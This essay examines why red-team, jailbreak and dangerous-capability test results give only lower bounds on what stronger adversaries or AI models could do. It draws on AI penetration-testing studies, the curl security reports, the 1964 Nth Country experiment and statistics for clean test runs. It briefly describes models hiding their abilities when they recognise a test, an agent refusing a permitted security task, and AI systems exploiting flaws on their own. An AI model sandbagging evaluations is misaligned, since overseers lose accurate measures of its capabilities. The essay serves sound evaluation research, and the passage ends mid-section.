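# Weaker attackers' ideas as lower bounds on what stronger adversaries could do

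## What does it mean to treat an attacker's idea as a lower bound?

In security testing, a stand-in attacker is a person or program that attacks a system on its owner's behalf, in place of a real adversary, who usually has more skill, time, money or computing power. The stand-in's results give the owner a lower bound on the danger, meaning that the true danger is at least that great. The owner would much rather have an upper bound, a level that the true danger does not exceed, because that would show how much protection is enough. Tests of ciphers, software and AI models mostly produce lower bounds, and people often overinterpret them.

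### How people test AI systems for danger

The usual stand-in for a real attacker is a red team. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *red team*, defines one as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attacks on an organisation so that the organisation can improve its defences. Red teams that work on AI models often look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a red team can adapt to the system it is testing, unlike a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. A red team's results therefore depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. Much of the attacking is now automated, with developers routinely having one model write the attacks and another judge whether they worked. *Comparison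 requires valid measurement* (2026) records the resulting confusion over what "AI red teaming" covers.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful or help someone do it. For hacking, testers often use a cyber range, a simulated computer network they can attack without causing harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

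How well a model does in such a test depends on how much effort the testers put into elicitation, which means bringing out the model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some techniques: using prompts that split a task into parts, giving the model tools such as a command line, generating many answers and keeping the best, and using a scaffold, which is software that leads the model through a task in repeated steps. Further training can also help. AISI says good elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times as much training computation would. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test brought out and what more effort or skill could bring out.

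Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Measuring it requires a comparison with people who lack the model, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team reports for rarely including one. The red-team exercise ends when harmful text appears, so nobody learns whether a user could act on the text or could have got as far with a web search. A lower bound on what people achieve with a model is therefore not a lower bound on uplift. If a group with the model completes at least 40 per cent of a task, the uplift could be large or nil, depending on how the group would have done without the model.

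### The argument from subsets

Let $W$ be the set of attacks that the weaker attacker knows, and $S$ the set open to the stronger adversary. Give every attack $a$ a value $v(a)$, say the number of machines it captures on a network of 100. Suppose the stronger adversary can do everything the weaker one can, so that $W$ is a subset of $S$. Take the best attack in $W$. It also belongs to $S$, so the best attack in $S$ must be worth at least as much:

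$$\max_{a \in W} v(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in S} v(a)$$

The proof relies on two assumptions that may not hold. An attack must be worth as much to the stronger adversary as to the weaker one, and the stronger adversary must pick the best attack it has.

Suppose a red team knows three attacks, A, B and C, which capture 10, 25 and 40 machines. The adversary knows these and two more, D and E. The table gives three possibilities for what D and E can do.

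| | D captures | E captures | Red team's best | Adversary's best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 15 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Small gap | 20 | 45 | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Large gap | 30 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 60 |

The red team reports 40 machines in every case, so nobody can tell from the report whether the gap is 0 or 60. More testing can raise the figure but not lower it, and the increase may be sudden. If the team happens to find E in the large-gap case, the figure jumps from 40 to 100.

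*Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, contrasts two extreme cases. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for people to play perfectly, so even a perfect machine can only draw against them. Someone in the eleventh century trying to cool a house, however, would understand running cold river water over nearby surfaces but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would lack the facts that explain why it works. A red team in that position cannot estimate the gap between its ideas and a stronger attacker's by listing what it might have missed, because it would not recognise the missing attack even if shown the design.

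The subset argument resembles one made about very capable AI. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent "instrumentally efficient", relative to some person, if its strategy always does at least as well by its own goals as the best strategy that person can think of. For example, if a modern chess program passes over the move an ordinary player had in mind, the player's move was probably worse. The entry adds that the agent must be able to search at least as wide a space of strategies as the person can, which is the assumption that $W$ lies inside $S$. One commenter objected that arguments about AI seldom need a system that is smarter than people in every way. That seems right, and the lower bound doesn't need one either, because the adversary only has to have the one attack on which the bound rests, or another as good.

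In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an attack by a superintelligent machine and called it his "lower-bound model". An untried attack gives a less reliable bound than a test result does, because how well it would work is a guess, and if it wouldn't work, it doesn't establish a bound.

### At least, about, at most

If a red team captured 40 machines, it follows only that an adversary could capture at least 40. A manager who concludes "about 40" is also assuming that the testers' best attack is nearly as good as any the adversary has, which may be reasonable if the testers and the adversary are much alike. Concluding "at most 40" requires assuming that no adversary has a better attack than the testers' best. These unsupported conclusions may persist because all three are true when there is no gap between the testers and the adversary, so a manager who has always treated the figure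 as a maximum may have been right every time so far.

An attack sets a lower bound on what stronger adversaries could do only if it actually succeeded. Riegler and colleagues had a group of small models attack Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, 225 times. An automated judge scored 40 per cent of the attacks as successes, but a human who read those responses found no usable harmful content in any of them.

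Owners who know their result is only a lower bound often add a safety margin between the measured result and the level that calls for action. Suppose the network's owner has decided to take it offline once an adversary could capture 60 machines. A test result of 40 leaves a margin of 20, which covers the small gap in the table but not the large one. The owner has to guess the size of the gap to choose a margin, because the test did not measure it.

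The experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models more computing power while they worked on problems, using one simple scaffold, larger budgets and repeated submissions. The paper describes its results as a "conservative lower bound" on what widely reproducible methods of this kind can achieve, since more elaborate search strategies might do better.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model it released in September 2026, counts refusals as successes on some capability tests, because models sometimes refuse questions they could have answered. It calls the resulting score "a conservative upper bound on performance", as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the card. The score is an upper bound with respect to refusals, since the model could not have scored higher on those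 questions, with the same prompts and tools, by refusing less. But a better prompt or another tool might have corrected some of its wrong answers, so the score is still a lower bound on what the model could do with better elicitation.

### Why a success settles more than a failure

A defence is safe against an adversary only if every attack the adversary can mount fails. One working attack is enough to beat it, whoever found the attack, so a defence that weak attackers beat will also fall to strong attackers who can repeat what they did. When weak attackers fail, this shows only that the attacks in $W$ do not work. A null result, meaning a test in which the testers found no successful attack or no measurable effect, leaves D and E unchanged.

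Few people in the field dispute this. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it "a commonplace" that tests give only a lower bound on capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, hold that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against assuming that risks are low because a red team found none, particularly if the team had limited access or resources.

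This asymmetry can appear within a single test. Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. Those three successes are enough to show that the model can carry out the attack. The seven failures only affect the estimate of how reliably it does so with that set-up.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies how differently a success and a null result bear on whether any elicitation can make a model produce a particular harmful output. If a procedure raises a false alarm one time in twenty, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by about 20. When the output is rare, a null result barely changes those odds, however many prompts the testers tried. The paper also shows where a clean result is stronger evidence than critics of testing acknowledge.

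A test that finds no failures can be good evidence about how often a model fails on a certain kind of prompt, depending on which rates are being compared. If the failure rate is 1 per cent, testers who try 520 prompts should see about five failures. Seeing none multiplies the odds in favour of a rate of 0.5 per cent over 1 per cent by almost fourteen. The same result multiplies the odds in favour of 0.05 per cent over 0.1 per cent by only about 1.3. A low failure rate is reassuring if a developer is worried about ordinary users, but less so if the worry is a determined adversary, who does not choose prompts at random and can reuse any that works.

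Repairs do not remove the asymmetry either. Suppose the owner of the network blocks A, B and C. The red team's best attack now captures nothing, but in the large-gap case the adversary still takes all 100 machines. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks to check that a new model resists them, which is sensible, but a perfect score on that list is weak evidence about jailbreaks that aren't on it. To go beyond its own list, the company took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra from an attacker model that had no part in generating the training data. That makes $W$ larger and less familiar to the defender, but the tests still cover only $W$. OpenAI later added a note about its alignment tests, which examine whether the model behaves as its developer intends, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

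### Why the question is pressing for AI models

Before an AI model is released, the people attacking it are mostly in-house staff and some outside specialists, but after release anyone with an account can try. BNN Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) that OpenAI had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026. If one user in a million looked for a way around the safeguards, a thousand people would be trying, with no release deadline to limit them. AISI notes that malicious users may differ widely in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. The testers have to represent all of these users, including the few who are better at attacking models than the testers are.

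The system under attack also changes after the test, because other people can build better software, or scaffolds, around an unchanged model. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison of publicly ranked scaffolds in which the same model passed from 20 to 80 per cent of a set of 89 tasks, and they argue that capability belongs to the model, the scaffold and the test protocol together. A developer who tested with a scaffold from the bottom of that ranking would have a true lower bound, but it would be a poor guide to what customers could do with a scaffold from the top.

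The model may also be more capable than the people who test it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. When the concern is what such a model might do on its own initiative, the testers are the weaker attackers and the model is the stronger one.

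Mahran works out how this affects the grading of a test. A model that can make finer distinctions than its evaluator can always ignore them and answer as a coarser model would. But a model that misses a distinction cannot fake it, and an evaluator who sees the distinction can expose the gap by probing both sides. Passing the test therefore sets a lower bound on what the model can tell apart, but no upper bound. Trying harder to elicit the model's abilities does not raise that lower bound. A sharper evaluator can raise it, but there may be no single evaluator sharp enough for a frontier system. Evaluators cannot tell from a pass whether they were sharp enough, because the result looks the same either way.

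## When does a weaker attacker's success carry over to a stronger one?

A red team's best result says something about a stronger adversary only if the adversary could match it. Take the network of 100 machines again, where the red team's best attack, C, captured 40. An owner who concludes that a stronger adversary could also capture at least 40 is relying on four premises:

1. The attack works when somebody carries it out.
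2. The adversary has everything the attack needs, which may include skill, access, money, time and a pair of hands.
3. The adversary faces the same target under the same conditions.
4. Nothing that matters has changed since the test. The owner has not repaired the flaw, for example.

If the owner is 90 per cent sure of each premise, and the premises are independent, the chance that all four hold is only about 66 per cent. If one fails, the red team's result gives little reason to think the adversary could capture 40 machines, though the adversary may have another way to do it.

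### Ideas that nobody has tried

Ideas that look good on paper often disappoint when somebody tries them. The best evidence on this comes from AI research rather than security. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had generated the other 24. Each researcher picked some topics, received an idea from them at random without learning who or what had produced it, and spent about 100 hours on it. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. Experts had already rated the ideas on paper, and 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The average ratings, out of 10, were:

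| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the experts' on every measure on paper but lower on every measure after execution, although with 43 projects that final difference could be chance. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the experts' on every measure, and these differences are statistically significant. On most measures, an idea's rating on paper correlated only weakly with its later rating, and the AI ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to excite them less after execution. This is partly because the first reviewers had often just assumed that the method would work, which one of them admitted was "pretty hard to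 predict."

The study covers one narrow kind of idea and a model that is now old. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and used a program to code each idea and run the experiment. On a task where the standard training method reached 48.0 per cent accuracy in mathematics, the best of 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 60.4 per cent. When the model was given its results and could try again, it reached 69.4 per cent, slightly above the best student result on the same problem in a Stanford course. On another task, training a small language model quickly, this kind of search cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

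Only the best of the 50 ideas matters for a lower bound, but someone has to test them all to find it. An attack that fails when a red team tries it might also work for someone better at implementing it. In the experiment, 84 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas for the mathematics task ran through to a valid result when Claude wrote the code, compared with only 42 per cent when GPT-5 wrote it.

A good enough expert could, to some extent, tell in advance which ideas will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system trained to predict which of two research ideas about language processing would perform better. It was right 64.4 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and did much better than the human experts. A red team could use such a system to decide what to try first. But the system was still wrong about a third of the time,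 and the better of two ideas may still not work.

Software maintainers have the same problem with security reports. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he describes a report generated with Claude Mythos Preview that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of review, the curl security team confirmed one. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent the project 45 more reports. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four, including one that had the problem backwards. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so it might have confirmed more than five a year earlier.

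Most of these reports were careful. Made-up reports had been so common that curl stopped paying for reports in January 2026, as the technology news site LWN reported, but Stenberg says they have practically disappeared since the spring. In the November batch, 41 of the 45 reports identified a real fault in the code. The scanner was much worse at judging whether an attacker could gain anything from the fault, and a lower bound on danger depends on that judgement.

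An untried idea from a brainstorm is a hypothesis, so it does not yet set a lower bound on what a stronger adversary could do. A longer list of ideas does not necessarily solve this. If each of 100 ideas had an independent 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be over 99 per cent, but ideas from one brainstorm are rarely independent. They may all fail together if, say, they all assume that the adversary can get hold of the same document. The 5 per cent is also a guess until somebody has tried a fair number of similar ideas.

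### What "stronger" has to mean

Suppose attack C requires a staff member's account, which the owner gave the red team to save time. A foreign intelligence service has far more skill and money than the red team and would rank above it in any overall ranking. But without an account it can't use C, and its best attack might be B, with 25 machines.

This can be put more exactly. Give an attacker a score $x_i$ for each kind of resource $i$, and let $n_i(a)$ be the least that attack $a$ requires. The attacker can carry out $a$ only if

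$$x_i \ge n_i(a) \quad \text{for every } i$$

An adversary that scores at least as high as the red team on every resource can do everything the red team can. If it scores lower on even one, it may be unable to carry out some of the red team's attacks, however high its other scores are. "Stronger" therefore has to mean at least as good in every respect that matters to the attack in question, not just better on average.

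Abilities are uneven enough for this to cause trouble in practice, particularly in comparisons between people and AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the capabilities of AI systems "jagged". *CREATE* (2026) compared people with eleven models on 80 picture puzzles that ask for a shared concept. People and models both solved 30, only people solved 26, only models solved 9, and nobody solved the other 15. The people were clearly stronger overall, with 56 puzzles to the models' 39, but assuming that they could solve any puzzle a model had solved would have been wrong for 9 of those 39.

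*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on a real computer network. Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's permission. Ten professionals looked for flaws in a university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. The researchers gave the same task to six existing AI agents and to two versions of ARTEMIS, their own scaffold, in which one model supervises a changing team of others. Each professional had up to ten hours of working time, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of the ARTEMIS runs.

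| | Flaws reported | Valid | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, better version | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, other version | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Six existing agents together | 19 | 12 | 7 |

The professionals reported 49 different flaws between them, with some overlap, and each found between 3 and 13 valid ones. Lin and colleagues also scored everyone on the difficulty and seriousness of what they found. The better version of ARTEMIS came second on that score, ahead of nine of the ten people. But the person in fourth place found 13 valid flaws and ARTEMIS found 9, so that person would have ranked higher on a simple count of valid flaws.

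ARTEMIS also missed things that weaker competitors found. Neither version reported a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, because finding it required working with a graphical screen, which the agents did badly. But both versions got into an older server that none of the ten professionals could get into. So for individual flaws, neither side's results were a lower bound on what the other could find.

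These agents ran on models from 2025, and models have improved since. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes AI prototypes that matched junior penetration testers in 2025, and raises the possibility that off-the-shelf models were beating human testers by 2026. Lin and colleagues expected better handling of screens to remove many of the weaknesses they saw, and perhaps it has. A higher total score wouldn't show this, because a model can improve a great deal on average and still fail at the one task an attack depends on. The owner would have to test the model on that task.

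Some attacks require physical abilities that the stronger attacker lacks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. What a person has done by hand is therefore not automatically a lower bound on what an AI system could do alone, even if the system plans better than the person. The system might get people to do the work, but then the attack also depends on their cooperation.

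A hint can easily help an attacker find a flaw it has missed. Lin and colleagues picked four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave it hints of varying detail. It found each flaw at least once. The researchers concluded that the agent had more trouble noticing the flaws than exploiting them. Publishing an attack gives every reader a very detailed hint, so an adversary who would never have thought of the attack then lacks, at most, the means to carry it out.

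### The same target under the same conditions

The test used the university's real network, but the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The better version of ARTEMIS made nine valid findings under those conditions, but an intruder might not be able to make as many while the staff were trying to stop it. Simulated networks without active defenders raise the same doubt.

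The time limit had the opposite effect. A normal penetration test lasts one to two weeks, so the ten-hour test probably understated what both the people and the agents could do. This doesn't weaken a lower bound, because if an attacker succeeded under worse conditions than the adversary will face, the adversary should succeed too. Only differences that made the test easier than a real attack undermine the inference, and the owner can't assume that differences that made it harder make up for them.

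In 2018 this question led to a public dispute about voting machines. Visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, could try to break into voting machines and mock election networks. The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS 2018), which represents US state officials, objected that this was a "pseudo environment" unlike any state's real systems. Visitors had unlimited physical access to the machines, and NASS said most of the machines were no longer in use. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON Vote Hacking Village Refute NASS 'Unfair' Claims* reports the organisers' reply that all but one were still in use, and that Ohio and Cook County, Illinois, had helped them copy parts of a real election. The organisers also said they had invited almost 7,000 election officials.

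If the organisers were right about the machines, that answers the complaint about old equipment but not the one about access. A successful break-in at the conference sets a lower bound on what people can do with unlimited time alone with a machine, but it shows very little about what a voter could do in a few minutes with poll workers in the room. The officials were right to question who could use such an attack, but the flaws were still real. An owner who reports a test result should include the level of access, for instance "at least 40 machines, for somebody who has a staff account".

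### What has changed since the test

Lin and colleagues published their paper only after the university had repaired every flaw they found. By then, the findings were no longer a lower bound on what an attacker could do to that network, though they were still evidence of what the agents had been able to do before the repairs.

Repairs can even make a stronger attacker look weaker than its predecessors. In the eight to ten months before the Mythos report, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing" and saw no sign that it was much better than the older tools. He may be right, but these counts don't show whether he is, because the earlier fixes had already removed the easier bugs, as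 he acknowledges. Using the earlier dozen as a lower bound on what the next tool would find would have given a large overestimate, whichever tool was better.

However, an attack can remain useful after the flaw it exploits is repaired. Stenberg reports that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, "an army of AI-using researchers" sets its models looking for similar mistakes or for gaps in the fixes. The original attack no longer works on the repaired version, but it gives them a new hypothesis about nearby code that takes little effort to test. A fix in curl's source code also doesn't protect a device until somebody updates it. Until then, the old attack still works on that device, so the lower bound still holds there.

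Attackers may hear of a flaw before an owner has the repair in place. Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled its less serious flaws in public from the start, because its maintainers could no longer handle so many reports in private. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before the repair reaches users.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964 the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment that involves all four premises. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France already had nuclear weapons, and officials wanted to know how hard it would be for the next country, the "Nth", to get them. The laboratory assigned some young physicists to find out. The question, as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), was about "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar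 with nuclear weapons", with access only to unclassified technology.

The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified government records, has compiled what is known. Two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, began the work. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They had to produce a "credible" design on paper for a weapon that would give a small nation real influence in its foreign relations. They could use published literature and unclassified computing help, but not secret information. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because the facial expression of someone who knew the answer could have revealed that they were on the right track.

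The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took almost three. Nobody built the device, so the design was an untested idea too, though better supported than most. After Dobson and Selden gave their final briefing at Livermore, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. The people judging the design had long experience with designs that were later tested, whereas the reviewers of the AI's research ideas had no such experience with new prompting methods. The Livermore verdict is good evidence, though a test would have been better.

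If the verdict was right, the experiment set a lower bound on what a country could do at the design stage. Any country with physicists as good as these, the same literature and similar computing help could get at least as far in about three years. Such a country might well be quicker. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain noted in a critique of the experiment that the physicists had chosen the problem that appealed to them as scientists, while a government might care more about quick results.

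The bound covers only teams at least as capable as these three physicists. When asked at a briefing, Frank thought that others might not have succeeded, because the laboratory selected its recruits strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. It is also hard to say whether the three were weaker than the scientists who built the first bombs during the Second World War. The wartime laboratory had far more people, including some of the best physicists in the world, but the three at Livermore knew from the start that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of published research to read. Because each group had advantages the other lacked, neither group's success would be a safe lower bound on the other's.

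The conditions are also in some doubt, because the physicists worked inside a weapons laboratory. Their report has a section on possible leaks of secret information, both at the laboratory and in print, but censors removed the details, so outsiders can't tell whether any leaks helped the physicists.

The experiment left almost every question about building a weapon unanswered. A country would first need the nuclear material, which the National Security Archive still regards as the greatest barrier. An appendix to the report estimated that a plant to produce it would typically cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. The country would also need practical skills that people learn by doing the work and that no document fully conveys. It may have plenty of good physicists and still lack the material, the plant and these skills. Frank remarked on the popular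 belief that the secret of the bomb could pass to another country "on a few pieces of paper", but thought that most technical people knew better.

### Could and would

In March 1963, a year before the experiment began, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There have never been that many. This is consistent with the experiment, which tested whether a small country could design a weapon. Some countries could have built one but decided not to, and others could have produced a design but not the fissile material. The number of nuclear powers doesn't show how many countries were in each position.

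A network owner's expected loss depends on both an adversary's ability and its intent, and a lower bound on ability doesn't measure intent. An adversary that could capture at least 40 machines will capture none if it has no interest in the network. The bound still matters because intentions can change faster than the owner can rebuild the network, and the owner may have many possible adversaries, any one of which could cause the loss.

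It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of treating unwillingness as inability. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, MAPTA, an existing agent running on GPT-5, scored zero because it refused the task outright. One of the two versions of ARTEMIS also ran on GPT-5, but it never refused and made six valid findings.

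## What follows when the weaker attackers find nothing?

Suppose a red team sends an AI model 520 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. Without a successful attack, the team has no lower bound on what an adversary could do, but it can put an upper limit on how often the model fails on requests like these.

### The rule of three

If the model fails on a proportion $p$ of such requests, and the requests are independent, the chance that it refuses all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually ask how high $p$ could be before a clean run becomes a one-in-twenty surprise:

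$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, and Kaur applies it to AI models. For 520 requests, the limit is 0.57 per cent, or one failure in 174. For 2,100 requests, the largest of eight test sets Kaur reviewed, it is 0.14 per cent.

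People call this a 95 per cent limit because, if the true rate were any higher, a run this clean would happen less than one time in twenty. The chance that the true rate lies below the limit isn't necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on which rates were likely before the test.

A null result puts an upper bound only on how often attacks from the testers' pool work, not on the damage the best attack could do. If a million such requests reach the model, a rate of 0.57 per cent allows 5,700 of them to succeed, and one may be enough to cause serious damage. The same arithmetic applies to a laboratory trial in which nobody succeeds.

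The requests also have to be independent, and they rarely are. Test writers tend to reword a few templates, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Kaur applies the standard correction, dividing the number of requests by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each family of similar requests and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 requests count as about 153 independent ones and the limit rises from 0.57 to about 2 per cent. The correction is approximate, but ignoring it always makes the model look safer.

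### How much a clean test should change anyone's mind

A developer may want to know whether a new model fails half as often as the old one. Kaur compares two hypotheses, a higher failure rate $p_u$ and a lower, acceptable rate $p_s$. The likelihood ratio shows how a clean test changes the odds of the higher rate:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

This formula produces the earlier contrast between common and rare failures in a run of 520 clean prompts. At rates of 0.001 and 0.0005 the ratio is 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher rate a 44 per cent chance afterwards.

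Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. The strongest evidence of safety is a result with no failures on any prompt the budget allows. Scoring the same answers again or combining them differently can't raise the ceiling. A stricter judge might raise it by counting more kinds of answer as failures, which would make failures less rare.

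Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean prompts a tester needs. The odds in each column of this table compare the rate in the column heading with half that rate.

| Aim of the clean test | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Make a clean run less than 5% likely at the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
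| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row to use depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, needs the last row. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, that takes 915 prompts, which is easy. If it is 1 in 10,000, that takes 92,097, more than forty times as many as the largest set Kaur reviewed. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, a test that finds nothing can't even halve the odds that the model is unsafe once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

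Some critics conclude from problems like these that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur calls this an overcorrection, because a clean run of about 300 prompts would be surprising if the model failed on 1 in 100, and seven of the eight test sets are at least that large. Kaur adds that, against this failure rate, a clean run of 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong evidence as a run with one failure. This is true but less striking than it sounds. A model with that failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence of a lower rate.

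The reply therefore works for common failures. For rare and catastrophic ones, Kaur largely agrees with the critics and recommends that testers look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

### Why the attack success rate is the wrong figure

One campaign by a good red team can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and, through false alarms, against 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it attacks a new model and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, because the team fails against 90 per cent of acceptable models but only 10 per cent of dangerous ones. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed test of a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds by the same factor.

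Suppose a second team also succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models, but reports success against 85 per cent of acceptable ones. This can happen if its judge is careless, as the automated judge was in the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4. A failure by this team cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of only 1.5. Even five independent failures by this team cut the odds less than a single failure by the first team does, although both teams could report the same 90 per cent success rate against dangerous models. A failure is stronger evidence when the procedure discriminates well, meaning that it succeeds much more often against dangerous models than against acceptable ones.

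To measure the first of these rates, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. The false alarm rate is harder to estimate. If a model recognises a test and hides its abilities, the procedure will catch it less often than it caught the control.

Testers can also fool themselves by miscounting independent trials. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and bases each one on the last answer, the whole sequence counts as one trial. Someone else has to start from the beginning to produce a second independent trial.

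### Estimating what a search has missed

A search that finds some flaws is still a null result about all the others. Two old statistical methods estimate how much it missed.

Alan Turing devised one of them during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose testers file 60 reports naming 25 different flaws, and 12 of the flaws appear in only one report. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will name a new flaw is the number of flaws seen once, divided by the number of reports:

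$$\frac{12}{60} = 20\%$$

If attackers have found most of the known flaws more than once, they are unlikely to find a new one, but if many flaws have been found only once, there are probably more to find.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) has data of roughly this kind. Twenty-four set-ups of AI models each searched for security flaws twice. Together they found 265 confirmed flaws, and the best set-up found 160. Of the 265 flaws, 38 were found by only one model and the other 227 by at least two. The models therefore made at least 492 finds (38 + 2 × 227), and the 38 make up less than 8 per cent of them. By the Good-Turing estimate, fewer than one in twelve finds by another model of the same general sort would be new.

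The estimate weights each flaw by how easily this kind of searcher finds it, so it doesn't mean the models had found 92 per cent of the flaws. A thousand more flaws that no such model can recognise would not change it.

Repeated requests to one model show the same problem. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short research ideas on a topic, and removing near-duplicates left only about 200. Late in such a run, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next idea is new is close to zero. That estimate is a reasonable forecast of what the model will produce next from the same prompt, but it doesn't show that the topic holds only 200 ideas.

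Newer models still gain from repetition when they look for software flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten models a set of 95 real flaws to rediscover. On average, a single pass found 68 per cent of the flaws that the same model found in four passes. Four passes by the strongest model found 65 of the 95 flaws, while one pass from each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68. Together, the forty passes by all ten models found 84. The researchers knew that 11 remained because they had started with a list of the flaws, which a team searching unfamiliar software doesn't have.

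### Two teams and their overlap

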